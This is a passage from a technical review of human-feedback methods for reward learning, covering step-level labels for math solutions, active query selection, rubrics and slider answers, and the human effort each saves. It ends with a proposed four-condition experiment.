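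The summaries often read like lists of events. Small signs of growing resentment, for example, may each be too minor for a chapter summary even if resentment is a main theme of the book, and no one working only from the chapter summaries can recover them. Training also rewarded each task separately, so a passage summary received no reward for including a detail that later improved the summary of the book. The researchers thought more training at the top level might improve coherence, but they found it difficult. Their last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. They also suggested letting raters consult the original text when a summary is confusing, although this would reduce the time saved.

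### Marking different errors at different levels

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, a separate team, split answers by type of error as well as by length. Their raters read a model's answer to a factual question, along with some reference passages, and marked three kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Unit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
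| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Clause | +1 or −1 |
| False or unverifiable claims | Sentence | +1 or −1 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A score learned from comparisons |

The researchers chose the first two units based on how well raters agreed. Raters often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well about whether a clause or sentence contained one.

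A separate reward model learns to predict each kind of error, and training adds up their scores with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. A sentence with a single clause that is relevant but false earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 as soon as the language model finishes writing it. An ordinary reward model would give one score at the end of the answer, with no indication of which sentence was at fault.

The same raters also compared whole answers. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, and so did comparing four answers in all six pairs. The experiment therefore compares the two kinds of feedback at roughly equal human time, unlike the 2018 driving study with feature questions.

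In a human evaluation on 200 questions, the model trained on marked errors made fewer factual mistakes. Its answers were more complete than those of the model trained on whole-answer comparisons on 39 questions and less complete on 19. For overall quality, people preferred its answers on 61 questions and the other model's on 49, with the rest tied. That gap could easily be due to chance. So the feedback clearly helped with the errors people had marked, but the evidence for better answers overall is weak.

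A second experiment, on reducing toxic text, shows more clearly why location helps. The labels came from Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on human annotations. One version rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered toxicity, while the other gave the whole text a single reward at the end. The sentence rewards add up to the same total, apart from a constant, so the versions differ only in where the reward arrives. Final toxicity was 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with a single reward.

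Someone still has to set the weights. When the researchers raised the weight on relevance, answers became shorter and left out more. When they removed the relevance model, answers became about three quarters longer, because the language model copied a lot of text from the passages. Raters marked one answer drawn from the model for each question, and the researchers did not actively select which answers to mark.

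### Final answers and steps

In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, so labeling a whole solution takes no human effort, but labeling its separate steps does. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that final-answer labels were enough to get a low rate of wrong answers on school problems. Feedback on steps, or something that approximates it, helped when the reasoning also had to be sound. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out will pass a final-answer check.

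Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, studied harder competition problems. People gave about 800,000 labels to the steps of 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4, marking each step positive, negative or neutral. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these labels and used it to pick the best of many solutions to each new problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

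This comparison is confounded because the step model was trained on actively selected solutions, while the final-answer model was trained on about ten times as many solutions drawn at random. The researchers therefore repeated it on a smaller scale, using the same solutions for both models and labels from their large reward model. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

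Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If a reward model gives nine steps a probability of 0.99 and one step 0.1, the product is 0.09, while the average would be 0.90 and hide the mistake. But multiplying also penalises longer solutions. At 0.97 per step, a solution with ten steps scores 0.74 and one with thirty scores 0.40.

### One solution, labelled several ways

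Suppose a model works through a problem in ten steps and makes its first mistake in step four, which leads to a wrong final answer. Checking the answer shows that at least one step is wrong, but not which.

If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step four, a person who labels every step makes ten judgements. The first four are useful, but the rest are hard to interpret, because step five may follow correctly from a false step four. Lightman and colleagues had raters stop at the first mistake, which takes four judgements here. For baseline models, *AutoPRM* (2024) also had annotators identify the first significant error, but then labelled every later step as incorrect. The same human answer would produce four labels under the first convention and ten under the second.

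A machine can look for the first mistake by having a model finish the solution several times from a given step. If none of these continuations reaches the right answer, the mistake has probably already happened. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a search that halves the range each time:

1. From step five, every continuation fails, so the mistake is in steps one to five.
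2. From step three, at least one succeeds, so the mistake is in step four or five.
3. From step four, every continuation fails, so the mistake is in step four.

The table assumes eight continuations per check. Testing every step takes nine checks because the result of step ten is already known.

| Method | Work | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks the final answer | 1 check | Some step is wrong |
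| Person labels every step | 10 judgements | Steps 1–3 are right, step 4 is wrong, and the rest is unclear |
| Person stops at the first mistake | 4 judgements | Steps 1–3 are right and step 4 is wrong |
| Model tests every step | 72 continuations | The same, if the checks are reliable |
| Model halves the range | 24 continuations | The same, if the checks are reliable |

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) speeds up the search for a solution's first mistake by starting where mistakes usually occur in problems of similar difficulty. In the paper's illustration, this takes two checks instead of three. Locating a mistake after step one requires at least two checks, one to show that the solution has gone wrong and another to show that it was still sound one step earlier.

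Using binary search to find the first mistake would not help a human rater. To say whether steps one to five are all correct, a person has to read all five. If the mistake is in step four, they would read only four steps by going in order and stopping there.

The checks can also produce wrong labels. Suppose the model still reaches the right answer in 5% of continuations from a wrong step, by correcting the mistake or by luck. With eight continuations, at least one succeeds 34% of the time. If that happens at step five, the search moves on to steps six to ten and labels step four as correct. On a hard problem, a correct step can be judged wrong. If only 20% of continuations from it succeed, all eight fail 17% of the time.

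### Sending people the convincing mistakes

Many wrong solutions contain obvious mistakes that a reward model can already detect, so human labels for them teach it little. Lightman and colleagues collected about 95% of their labels with a procedure designed to avoid this:

1. The solution-writing model produces many solutions to each problem.
2. A program checks the final answers and keeps the wrong ones.
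3. The current reward model scores the remaining solutions, and the highest-scoring ones go to raters.
4. Raters label the steps in order, stopping at the first mistake.
5. The researchers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far and repeat the process.

They did this for ten rounds. If a solution scores high but its answer is wrong, the reward model has misjudged at least one step. If the model gives each step in the earlier example a probability of 0.97, the solution scores 0.74 and is likely to reach a rater. If it gives step four a probability of 0.1, the solution scores much lower and probably won't reach one, since the model has already detected the mistake.

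Like the hierarchical guidance of Le and colleagues, this method uses coarse labels to choose where to collect fine ones, but its coarse labels come from a program. It therefore needs problems with known answers, which rules out most essays. Although the method focuses on wrong solutions, 74% of the steps that people labelled this way were correct, because most wrong solutions begin with correct steps.

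The paper reports that active selection made labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient, in an experiment where a large reward model labelled the steps instead of people. The researchers trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. They then built training sets from the solutions it rated most convincing, with 80% chosen from the wrong solutions and 20% from all those that remained. They got the 2.6 figure by comparing how fast performance rose with the amount of data under this scheme and under random selection.

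The labelling model was trained on human labels, so the figure is somewhat tied to human judgement. But solutions that fool a reward model may also fool people, and the simulation could not measure how often. It also tested a simpler procedure than the one used with raters. When the researchers retrained the selecting model between rounds, as they had when collecting human labels, the process became unstable and the results were no better. They expected retraining to help but had no concrete evidence. The gain also shrank for the largest training set, possibly because that set used up a fifth of the available solutions.

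### Models as labellers

Researchers have since automated most of this labelling. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a dataset of 1.5 million automatic step labels, almost twice the number of human labels Lightman and colleagues used. Active selection is still useful, but now it mostly reduces computation. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), for example, adapts the amount of search for each step instead of fixing it in advance.

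In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) label each step by how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer relative to plausible wrong ones, instead of using continuations. This cut the time needed to build a dataset by 84% and the number of generated tokens by 98%. Reward models trained on these labels were also more accurate than those trained on labels from continuations.

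The most direct successor to the 2023 selection method is ActPRM, which Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, base on uncertainty about steps. Their reward model has a set of separate prediction heads, with 32 being about enough, and each head estimates the probability that a step is correct. A step counts as uncertain in either of two cases:

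- The average estimate lies between 5% and 95%.
- The heads' estimates differ, with a standard deviation above 0.005.

The system sends a solution for labelling if any step up to the first predicted mistake is uncertain, and discards it otherwise. In the ten-step example, uncertainty about step three would trigger a request, but uncertainty about step eight would not if the model had already predicted a mistake in step four. The system therefore uses uncertainty about steps to choose whole solutions, and does not request labels for single steps.

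The language model QwQ-32B gave all the labels. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, training with active selection matched training on the full pool while using half the labels. With the same number of labels, the resulting model was 3.3 percentage points better than one trained with random selection at finding the first mistake in solutions from ProcessBench, a standard test. The researchers then applied the method to over a million solutions and labelled 53% of them. The final model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, slightly above the best previous model of its size, at an estimated 20% of that model's labelling cost. Because the lower cost comes from both better selection and a simpler labelling procedure, the comparison with random selection better measures what active querying contributed.

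Duan and colleagues also report that a similar model trained on the 2023 human labels scored only 56.5%, which helps to explain why recent researchers have relied on model labels. The human dataset was smaller and covered a narrower range of problems, so the result does not show that people are worse at labelling steps. The labelling model itself scored 81.6%, so some of its labels were wrong too.

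Related work selects examples for other kinds of labels. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) measures uncertainty about each intermediate concept in a classification to choose which texts a language model annotates. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) covers choosing which problems should get answer labels during training.

In several recent studies, people check what a machine has marked instead of labelling from scratch. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), researchers corrected pre-filled labels, which let them concentrate on the difficult steps. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a person examined 180 solutions in which GPT-5.6 Sol had found mistakes and confirmed that each contained a mistake. Of 30 solutions that the model had passed, 29 had no errors and one was ambiguous.

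Judging a particular step is harder. For *ARBOR* (2026), four language researchers looked at steps that a program had flagged as reasoning failures, each shown with its neighbouring steps. They confirmed 110 of the 176 cases they could decide, or 63%. They could not decide some others from the text, for example when the answer depended on whether a line of reasoning the model had abandoned could still have worked. With this kind of checking, people read only a small part of a long solution, but they miss mistakes in the parts that were not flagged.

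### Joining step scores to a verdict on the whole

A solution can have sound steps but fail to answer the question, so some methods give separate credit for steps and results. In *PEER* (2025), which concerns empathetic conversation, a reward model gives 0.5 points for each of three reasoning steps and up to 0.5 for the final reply. Good reasoning followed by a poor reply can therefore earn 1.5 points, while poor reasoning followed by a good reply earns only 0.5. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on questions about images, uses a weighted average instead:

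R = α · R_answer + (1 − α) · R_criteria.

R_answer is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and R_criteria is the weighted share of criteria that a language model marks as met. If α is 0.5, a response with the right answer that meets half of the criteria by weight scores 0.75. A response with certain serious faults gets no credit for either part.

Other methods mix levels during training. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a reward model trained on both single steps and merged pairs of neighbouring steps. A merged pair can show that a later step corrected an earlier one, which separate labels would miss. The extra examples come from existing data, so nobody has to answer more questions. *BioPRM* (2026) applies the idea to laboratory protocols. Its verifier predicts a judgement for each step, a type of error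 and a separate judgement of the whole protocol.

Laboratory work is a useful test because most evidence for step labels comes from mathematics, where mistakes are relatively clear-cut. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether models trained this way can also find errors in fields such as medicine and law.

### Splitting a judgement into criteria

For tasks without a checkable answer, many researchers now use a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic reward for a response y to a prompt x as

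r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y),

where s is the score on criterion c_k and w_k is its weight. This is the same kind of splitting as Torne and colleagues' separate axes for robots, but there people judged each axis. With rubrics, people often write the criteria and a language model applies them.

This division of labour lets a small amount of human work supply rewards for many responses. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment with 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria. A language model scored every response during training, at a total cost of about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. Style and format improved most, while some criteria about facts and content remained unmet. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training with model-judged checklists worked significantly better than training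 with overall ratings on a numerical scale.

Models can write the criteria too, but less well than people. *RubricBench* (2026) compared judges that used their own criteria with judges that used criteria written by people. The human criteria led to better verdicts, and giving the models more computing time did not close the gap. So writing criteria may be a better use of people's time than applying them. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) proposes keeping only criteria that different judges apply consistently. It estimates this consistency from model verdicts and a small set of human labels. But judges could consistently apply a criterion that no expert would consider important.

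*RubricEval* (2026) found that models are more reliable when they judge each criterion separately, probably because they overlook some when given the whole list. Judging criteria separately takes more computation, since the model has to process the response again for each one. People can save time by judging several qualities together, as they did in Torne and colleagues' robot study.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the main weakness of rubrics to how the verdicts on separate criteria are combined. Suppose a medical answer meets four of five equally weighted criteria but doesn't tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A weighted sum still gives it 0.8. In the paper's experiments, training on such sums raised rubric scores but made answers less appropriate. Grouping the same criteria into units that earn credit only if every criterion in the unit is met recovered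 about a third of the loss. Having the judge give one overall score after seeing the full list recovered nearly 40%. Criteria can thus help a judge even when adding up separate verdicts doesn't work well.

Most rubric methods have the judge apply every criterion. *Health-SCORE* (2026) instead uses a language model to pick the criteria relevant to each medical question, and the model's choices matched human rubrics 83% of the time. Because the model selects for relevance, it can still keep criteria that every response meets.

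*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to active querying. It borrows a method from educational testing, where a question that every student answers correctly doesn't help to rank them. The system estimates how well each criterion separates the current responses, then uses these estimates to weight the verdicts and choose which criteria to judge. Across four sets of tasks, the trained model's average score on the criteria was 1.7 points higher than with a standard training method. That figure covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the choice of criteria contributed. The judges were also models, for which an extra criterion costs a fraction of a cent. The same selection rule could save far more if experts gave the verdicts, but experts who interpreted the criteria differently would be less consistent than the rule assumes.

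## How much human effort do these methods save over passive labelling?

A multi-level method with active querying differs from passive labelling in both the kind of question it uses and how it selects questions. Either change could reduce human effort, so a study that makes both at once cannot show which one saved effort.

The selection gain is the improvement from choosing questions instead of drawing them at random, with the kind of question held fixed. The level gain is the improvement from asking at two or more levels instead of one, with the selection rule held fixed. In an invented example, four systems each get half an hour of a passenger's time and then predict the passenger's next 100 choices.

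| What the system asks | Random questions | Active questions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips | 70 correct | 76 correct |
| Comparisons with reasons | 74 correct | 78 correct |

The system that asks for reasons and chooses its questions beats passive labelling with plain comparisons by 8 choices. Choosing questions alone gains 6 choices and asking for reasons alone gains 4, so the two gains overlap. Reasons add only 2 choices when the system already chooses its questions, and a paper that reported only the combined difference might wrongly credit it to the reasons.

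### Queries, answers or minutes

The effort saved by the driving chains of Basu and colleagues depends on whether it is counted in queries, answers or time. Three hundred chains with two comparisons each require 600 answers, and the person also has to watch 300 context clips. If every clip lasts 4 seconds and each answer takes another 3, a chain, with five clips and two answers, takes 26 seconds, and an ordinary comparison takes 11. If 300 chains teach a system as much as 650 ordinary comparisons, the chains take 130 minutes in total and the comparisons about 119.

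| Unit | 300 chains | 650 comparisons | Effect of using chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 300 | 650 | 54% fewer |
| Answers | 600 | 650 | 8% fewer |
| Clips watched | 1,500 | 1,300 | 15% more |
| Minutes | 130 | 119 | 9% more |

The same result can look like a saving of more than half or like a small loss. Without the 20 minutes spent on context clips, the chains would be slightly quicker than the comparisons.

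Minutes are the fairest of these units when questions differ in length, provided they include any time the person spends waiting for the next question. They still don't measure how tiring a question is. Counting queries is fair only if both methods ask the same kind of question. Most tests of active against random selection do this, so the effort saved by selecting questions actively is much easier to measure than the effort saved by asking them at different levels.

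Many experiments also fix the number of labels and compare scores, which does not directly give a saving. Suppose a learner's error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, and active selection makes the error 10% lower than random selection does at every n. The active learner then needs 0.9² = 81% as many labels to reach the same error, a saving of 19%. But if the random learner has levelled off, it could need many times as many labels to close a 10% gap in error. Converting scores into effort therefore requires the whole learning curve.

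### Choosing questions for a neural network

Christiano and colleagues' mixed results with active querying in 2017 may have come from their crude measure of uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing a neural network's uncertainty in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), using information gain to select queries in every case.

The experiments used 12 tasks from a standard collection of recorded behaviour, including simulated walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. Each learner started with 8 labelled pairs of segments and then received 60 more labels, either for random pairs or for pairs it selected from a pool of 150,000. A program gave the labels and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong.

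Their own method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions of the network's weights. It updates its belief after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for following a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The other methods were

- an ensemble of five separately trained networks,
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network,
- the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best-fitting network, and
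- a sampler that draws many versions of the network's last layer.

The table shows how well each learner predicted held-out answers over the whole session, relative to the best learner. Its values are calculated from the average differences that Zhou and Biyik report, so rounding could shift them by about 0.01.

| Method | Random questions | Active questions | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 (p = 0.077) |
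| Last-layer sampler | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 (p < 0.001) |
| Ensemble | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.12 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.04 (p = 0.011) |
| Dropout | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.02 (p = 0.825) |

Active selection clearly helped three of the five learners, and it helped the ensemble most. But PreferenceEKF with random questions did better than the ensemble with actively selected ones. Improving how the learner uses the answers helped more here than improving the choice of questions, and it takes no extra effort from the person answering.

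This also makes the gain from selecting questions hard to interpret on its own. PreferenceEKF may have gained little because it already learned a lot from random answers. Dropout, which had plenty of room to improve, gained nothing, perhaps because its uncertainty estimates were too poor to rank the questions well.

The selection rule also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by disagreement or plain uncertainty about the answer instead of information gain, neither PreferenceEKF nor the last-layer sampler did better with active questions than with random ones. Computing time could also cancel out the savings in human effort. With active questions, the last-layer sampler took more than 60 times as long to run as PreferenceEKF and reached almost the same accuracy.

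### Better rewards do not always give better behaviour

People who train robots want good behaviour, not just accurate predictions of their answers to queries. Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the rewards learned by each method and found that the agents all performed about equally well. Judged by agent performance, no method saved effort over the others, despite the clear differences in the previous table.

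The benchmarks may be part of the explanation. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied agents that learn only from recorded behaviour, as Zhou and Biyik's agents did. Before testing any questions, they replaced the true reward with zero or another constant. In many datasets this made little difference. On one dataset of a hopping robot, the agent scored 1,193 with a constant reward and 1,152 with the true one. When the recordings are good, an agent can largely copy them without needing any labels, so such a dataset can't be used to tell whether a method saves labels.

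Shin and colleagues therefore concentrated on five datasets where training on a meaningless reward clearly hurt performance. They combined two measures of uncertainty (an ensemble and dropout) with two selection rules (disagreement and information gain). A program labelled the pairs without error. In the mazes, the learner started with 5 random pairs and added one per round. On Halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, it started with 50 pairs and added 10 per round. In the table, a score of 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

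| Task | Random | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Halfcheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
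| Average | 87.1 | 97.5 | 102.3 | 71.9 | 69.4 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five tasks. In their discussion, Shin and colleagues say it did so on all five, but random selection did much better on the merging traffic task. Information gain with the ensemble has the highest average only because of the kitchen task. Over the other four tasks it averages 88.2, slightly below random selection at 89.0. Both dropout methods did worse than random selection on most tasks. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

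The results also depended on the algorithm that trained the agent. With a different algorithm, ensemble disagreement scored lower than random selection in both mazes, with 54.8 versus 87.0 in the small one and 33.1 versus 41.1 in the medium one. The same rule for choosing questions can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on the training algorithm, which plays no part in choosing them.

On Halfcheetah, whether active selection saves labels, and how many, depends on the measure. Active selection with dropout and disagreement saved a third of the labels when measured by the reward model's accuracy: the model ranked 87.5% of held-out pairs correctly after 100 labels, while random questions took 150 labels to reach 87.3%. But the agent trained with active selection performed worse, scoring 84.4 compared with 96.1 for random questions.

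Active selection may also help only during part of the learning process. On the same robot, Shin and colleagues found that disagreement had its clearest advantage when the learner started with 50 random labels, and a smaller one with 25 or 100. They suggest that 25 labels were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreements are informative, while 100 random labels were nearly enough by themselves. Choosing labels carefully may therefore add little for a designer who expects to collect hundreds, and may not work well for one who can collect only a handful.

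### When people give the answers

There is less evidence from people, and it is more mixed. In a pilot study by Shin and colleagues, six people each compared 100 random pairs from the medium maze, and the learner used 15 of the answers. Choosing the 15 by ensemble disagreement gave an average score of 117.3, while choosing them at random gave 119.8. Using the true reward gave 134.6.

The researchers had collected the answers in advance because the ensemble could not retrain fast enough between questions. This left the learner only 100 pairs to choose from, and they argue that active selection needs a larger pool to be useful. When they pooled all 600 answers, selection by disagreement went from trailing the baseline to roughly matching it, at 122.6 to 122.5. This fits their explanation but does not establish it, since active selection still had no real lead.

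Zhou and Biyik also tried crowdsourced labels from other researchers. None of their five learners did better with active questions than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labels mixed the preferences of many people, which a learner with a single reward cannot represent. Active selection could make this worse, because a pair on which people disagree may keep looking informative however often the system asks about it.

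Active selection has done better when each person taught their own small reward model. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), 18 people taught a robot how to serve a drink, giving 10 answers under each method. Questions chosen by information gain led to better predictions of people's later answers than random questions did (p < 0.001). People also rated the resulting behaviour higher, though this result was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). In Myers and colleagues' user studies, active selection needed about 10% to 35% fewer rankings.

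These savings are modest, and they come from robot tasks with short sessions. The reward in the serving task depended on five factors that the researchers had told people about, such as the type of drink and the robot's speed. Keeping a belief accurate is much easier over five factors than over a neural network's weights, which may be why the results from people look better in this task than in the maze study. The experiments don't show whether the savings would hold if people compared whole answers from a language model, where a single pair may take minutes to read and the reasons for a preference are far more varied.

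### A saving depends on the baseline

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports larger savings, but over different competing methods. On simulated robot tasks, it reports at least four times the feedback efficiency of existing methods. For example, its method learned to lock a door almost every time with 250 labels, while the others needed 1,000 or more.

The method picks its questions in three steps:

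1. It draws pairs of segments at random from the robot's recent experience.
2. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement, and so discards those in which the gripper hovers in one place.
3. From these, it selects the pairs whose main directions of movement differ most.

The idea is that people can compare such clips easily and will give more reliable answers. Unlike information gain, the rule does not use the reward model's uncertainty.

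The figure of four compares the full method with others that also chose their questions actively, by disagreement, by the variety of states, or by relevance to the robot's current behaviour, so it doesn't measure the saving over passive labelling. Part of the gain also comes from a bonus that the full method gives the robot for exploring states that people seem to like but that it has rarely visited. When Ni and colleagues removed either this bonus or the rule for selecting questions, the method still did better than the one they had built on, but it did best with both. The selection rule helped most with locking the door, and the bonus helped most with pressing a handle.

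In these experiments too, a program answered the questions using the true reward. No comparison is hard for a program, so the experiments cannot test the main reason for preferring easy ones. The benefit could be larger with people. When the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong, performance fell sharply, so a rule that prevented such mistakes might save a lot of effort. But the rule might also skip important questions, for example when the right behaviour is to hold still.

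### Letting people say how much better

A system can change how a person answers instead of which pair they see. Wilde and colleagues replaced the choice between two clips with a slider. The middle means the clips are equally good, and each end means a strong preference for one of them.

In their model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward, until the difference is so large that the person moves the slider all the way. Suppose a passenger does this for any difference of 5 or more. If clip A is better by 2, they move the slider 40% of the way towards A. A choice would show only that A is better, while the slider also shows roughly by how much. Each slider in the user studies had 21 positions, so one answer can carry up to 4.4 bits, compared with up to 1.6 bits for a choice with an "about equal" option.

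In simulation, the researchers varied the form of the answer and the selection rule independently to separate their effects, as in the invented example with reasons. The simulated people rated driving clips on ten features. The table shows how closely the direction of the learned weights matched the correct one after 20 answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Maximum regret is the 2020 rule that looks for the two rewards that would be worst to confuse.

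| Selection rule | Choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Switching from random questions to information gain added 0.13 with choices and 0.11 with sliders. Switching from choices to sliders added 0.11 with random questions and 0.09 with information gain. The two improvements were similar in size and nearly additive. Sliders with random questions did nearly as well as choices with information gain, so a designer who cannot run an active learner might get much of the benefit just by switching to sliders.

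Real people used the slider less precisely than the simulation assumed. The simulation gave the slider's position a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers used pilot trials to estimate the same figure for people, and got 0.35. At 0.35, a person who means to put the slider 40% of the way from the middle towards A would end up on B's side about one time in eight. At 0.1, this would almost never happen.

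Sliders still helped in two user studies by Wilde and colleagues, one with 18 people and questions chosen at random, the other with 14 people and questions chosen by information gain. In both, slider answers led to better predictions of ten further answers (p < 0.001). The main test used slider questions, so part of the improvement may come from learning how each person uses a slider. Ratings of the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly between the two forms of question.

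People found choices slightly but consistently easier than the slider, and they did not find the slider more expressive. The studies compared equal numbers of answers, not equal time, so the results leave out the extra effort of placing a slider. Unlike chains and longer clips, a slider gives the person nothing extra to watch. A multi-level system could use a slider at any level, but the slider does not add a level, because the person still judges the same clips in the same detail.

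### How long the clips are

The length of the segments in a query can matter more than how the system selects them. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on feedback from several teachers with conflicting aims, such as running fast and saving energy. They normally drew pairs of segments at random. Selecting the pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain helped only modestly, while changing segment length made a bigger difference.

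This evidence can help designers decide what to work on first, but it doesn't show that longer segments save human time. The teachers in these tests were programs, which can judge a segment of any length instantly, whereas people have to watch it. Longer clips were less informative per frame in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, so the length that needs the fewest labels may not take the least human time. The test also didn't mix several lengths in one session, as a multi-level system would.

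In a small trial by Adikari and colleagues, two of the researchers acted as teachers and each compared 200 pairs of 50-step segments in under 30 minutes, or less than 9 seconds per pair. At 9 seconds each, the 3,900 labels per teacher in the main simulations would take nearly 10 hours. The smallest budget they simulated, 260 labels, would take 39 minutes and still produced adequate behaviour. In this case, accepting a somewhat worse agent would save far more time than active selection, which gave only a modest gain. The teachers knew the method and the task well, so other people might be slower.

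### Which gain each study measured

This table covers the main multi-level studies and theories. "Selection" marks a comparison between active and random selection for the same kind of question. "Level" marks a comparison between a multi-level or coarser design and an ordinary single-level one.

| Study | What people or programs judge | Unit in the main comparison | Selection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
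| Basu and colleagues (2018) | A choice and its reason | Queries | No | Yes |
| Basu and colleagues (2019) | Chains of two comparisons | Queries | Yes, simulated | No |
| Peng and colleagues | A choice and the features behind it | Comparisons | No | Yes |
| Hwang and colleagues | A choice and a reason in words | Comparisons collected in advance | No | Yes |
| Hirota and colleagues | What to change in one trajectory | Answers, with time recorded | Yes | Yes |
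| Torne and colleagues | Each quality separately | Pairs and labels | No | Yes |
| Merker and colleagues | A comparison focused on one feature | Queries | No | Partly |
| Yan and Lipton | Goals and steps | Comparisons, in theory only | No | No |
| Pinsler and colleagues | Results of attempts | Robot attempts | No | Yes, simulated |
| Bougie and Ichise | Subgoals | Answers | No | Yes, but with access to the game score |
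| *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* | Groups of images | Estimated human time | No | Yes, mostly simulated |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Groups of clips | Minutes | No | Yes, but people also picked the groups |
| Bukharin and colleagues | An order of criteria | No human effort measured | No | No |
| Wu, Ouyang and colleagues | Summaries at several levels | No single-level comparison | No | No |
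| Wu, Hu and colleagues | Errors in clauses, sentences and answers | Minutes | No | Yes |
| Lightman and colleagues | Steps and final answers | Solutions | Yes, labelled by a model | Yes, labelled by a model |
| Duan and colleagues | Steps in a solution | Model labels | Yes | No |

Only Hirota and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues measured the gains from both active selection and an extra level, and they did so in separate experiments. Neither result shows whether the two methods complement each other or are mostly redundant. Few of the studies held human time roughly equal, and those that did either omitted the selection rule or changed it along with the level.

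The slider simulation comes closest to the missing test, because it tried each of two forms of answer with several selection rules. A comparable experiment on levels could give the same people four groups of questions, some only about driving clips and others about both clips and whole journeys.

| Condition | Levels | How the system picks questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clips only | At random |
| 2 | Clips only | Highest information gain per second |
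| 3 | Clips and journeys | At random, with a fixed share of time for each level |
| 4 | Clips and journeys | Highest information gain per second |

Each person would spend 30 minutes on each condition, in a random order and on different days. The 30 minutes would include time spent watching, thinking, answering and waiting. All four conditions should use the same reward model, the same few starting labels and the same pool of driving data. Otherwise, gains from a better learner could be mistaken for gains from better questions, as the comparison between PreferenceEKF and the ensemble shows. The third condition needs a fixed split of time between clips and journeys because drawing equal numbers of each would use most of the 30 minutes on journeys.

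Afterwards, each person would answer a separate set of random questions about both clips and journeys, and would choose between drives based on the four learned rewards. Testing on clips alone would favour the first two conditions. If the researchers also saved the reward model every few minutes, they could work out how long each condition took to match the first condition's final accuracy, and so measure the saving in minutes.

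The selection gain is the average improvement from the first condition to the second and from the third to the fourth. The level gain is the average improvement from the first to the third and from the second to the fourth. Subtracting one of the two selection improvements from the other would show whether the selection and level gains overlap. In the slider simulation, this difference was 0.11 − 0.13 = −0.02, a slight overlap.

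Detecting an overlap takes about four times as many participants as detecting a gain of the same size, if the four scores are equally noisy and their errors are independent. If 35 people were enough to detect the gain, detecting an overlap of the same size would take about 140 people and 280 hours of answering. A first study could reasonably measure only the two gains.

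## What makes answers at different levels unreliable or hard to combine?

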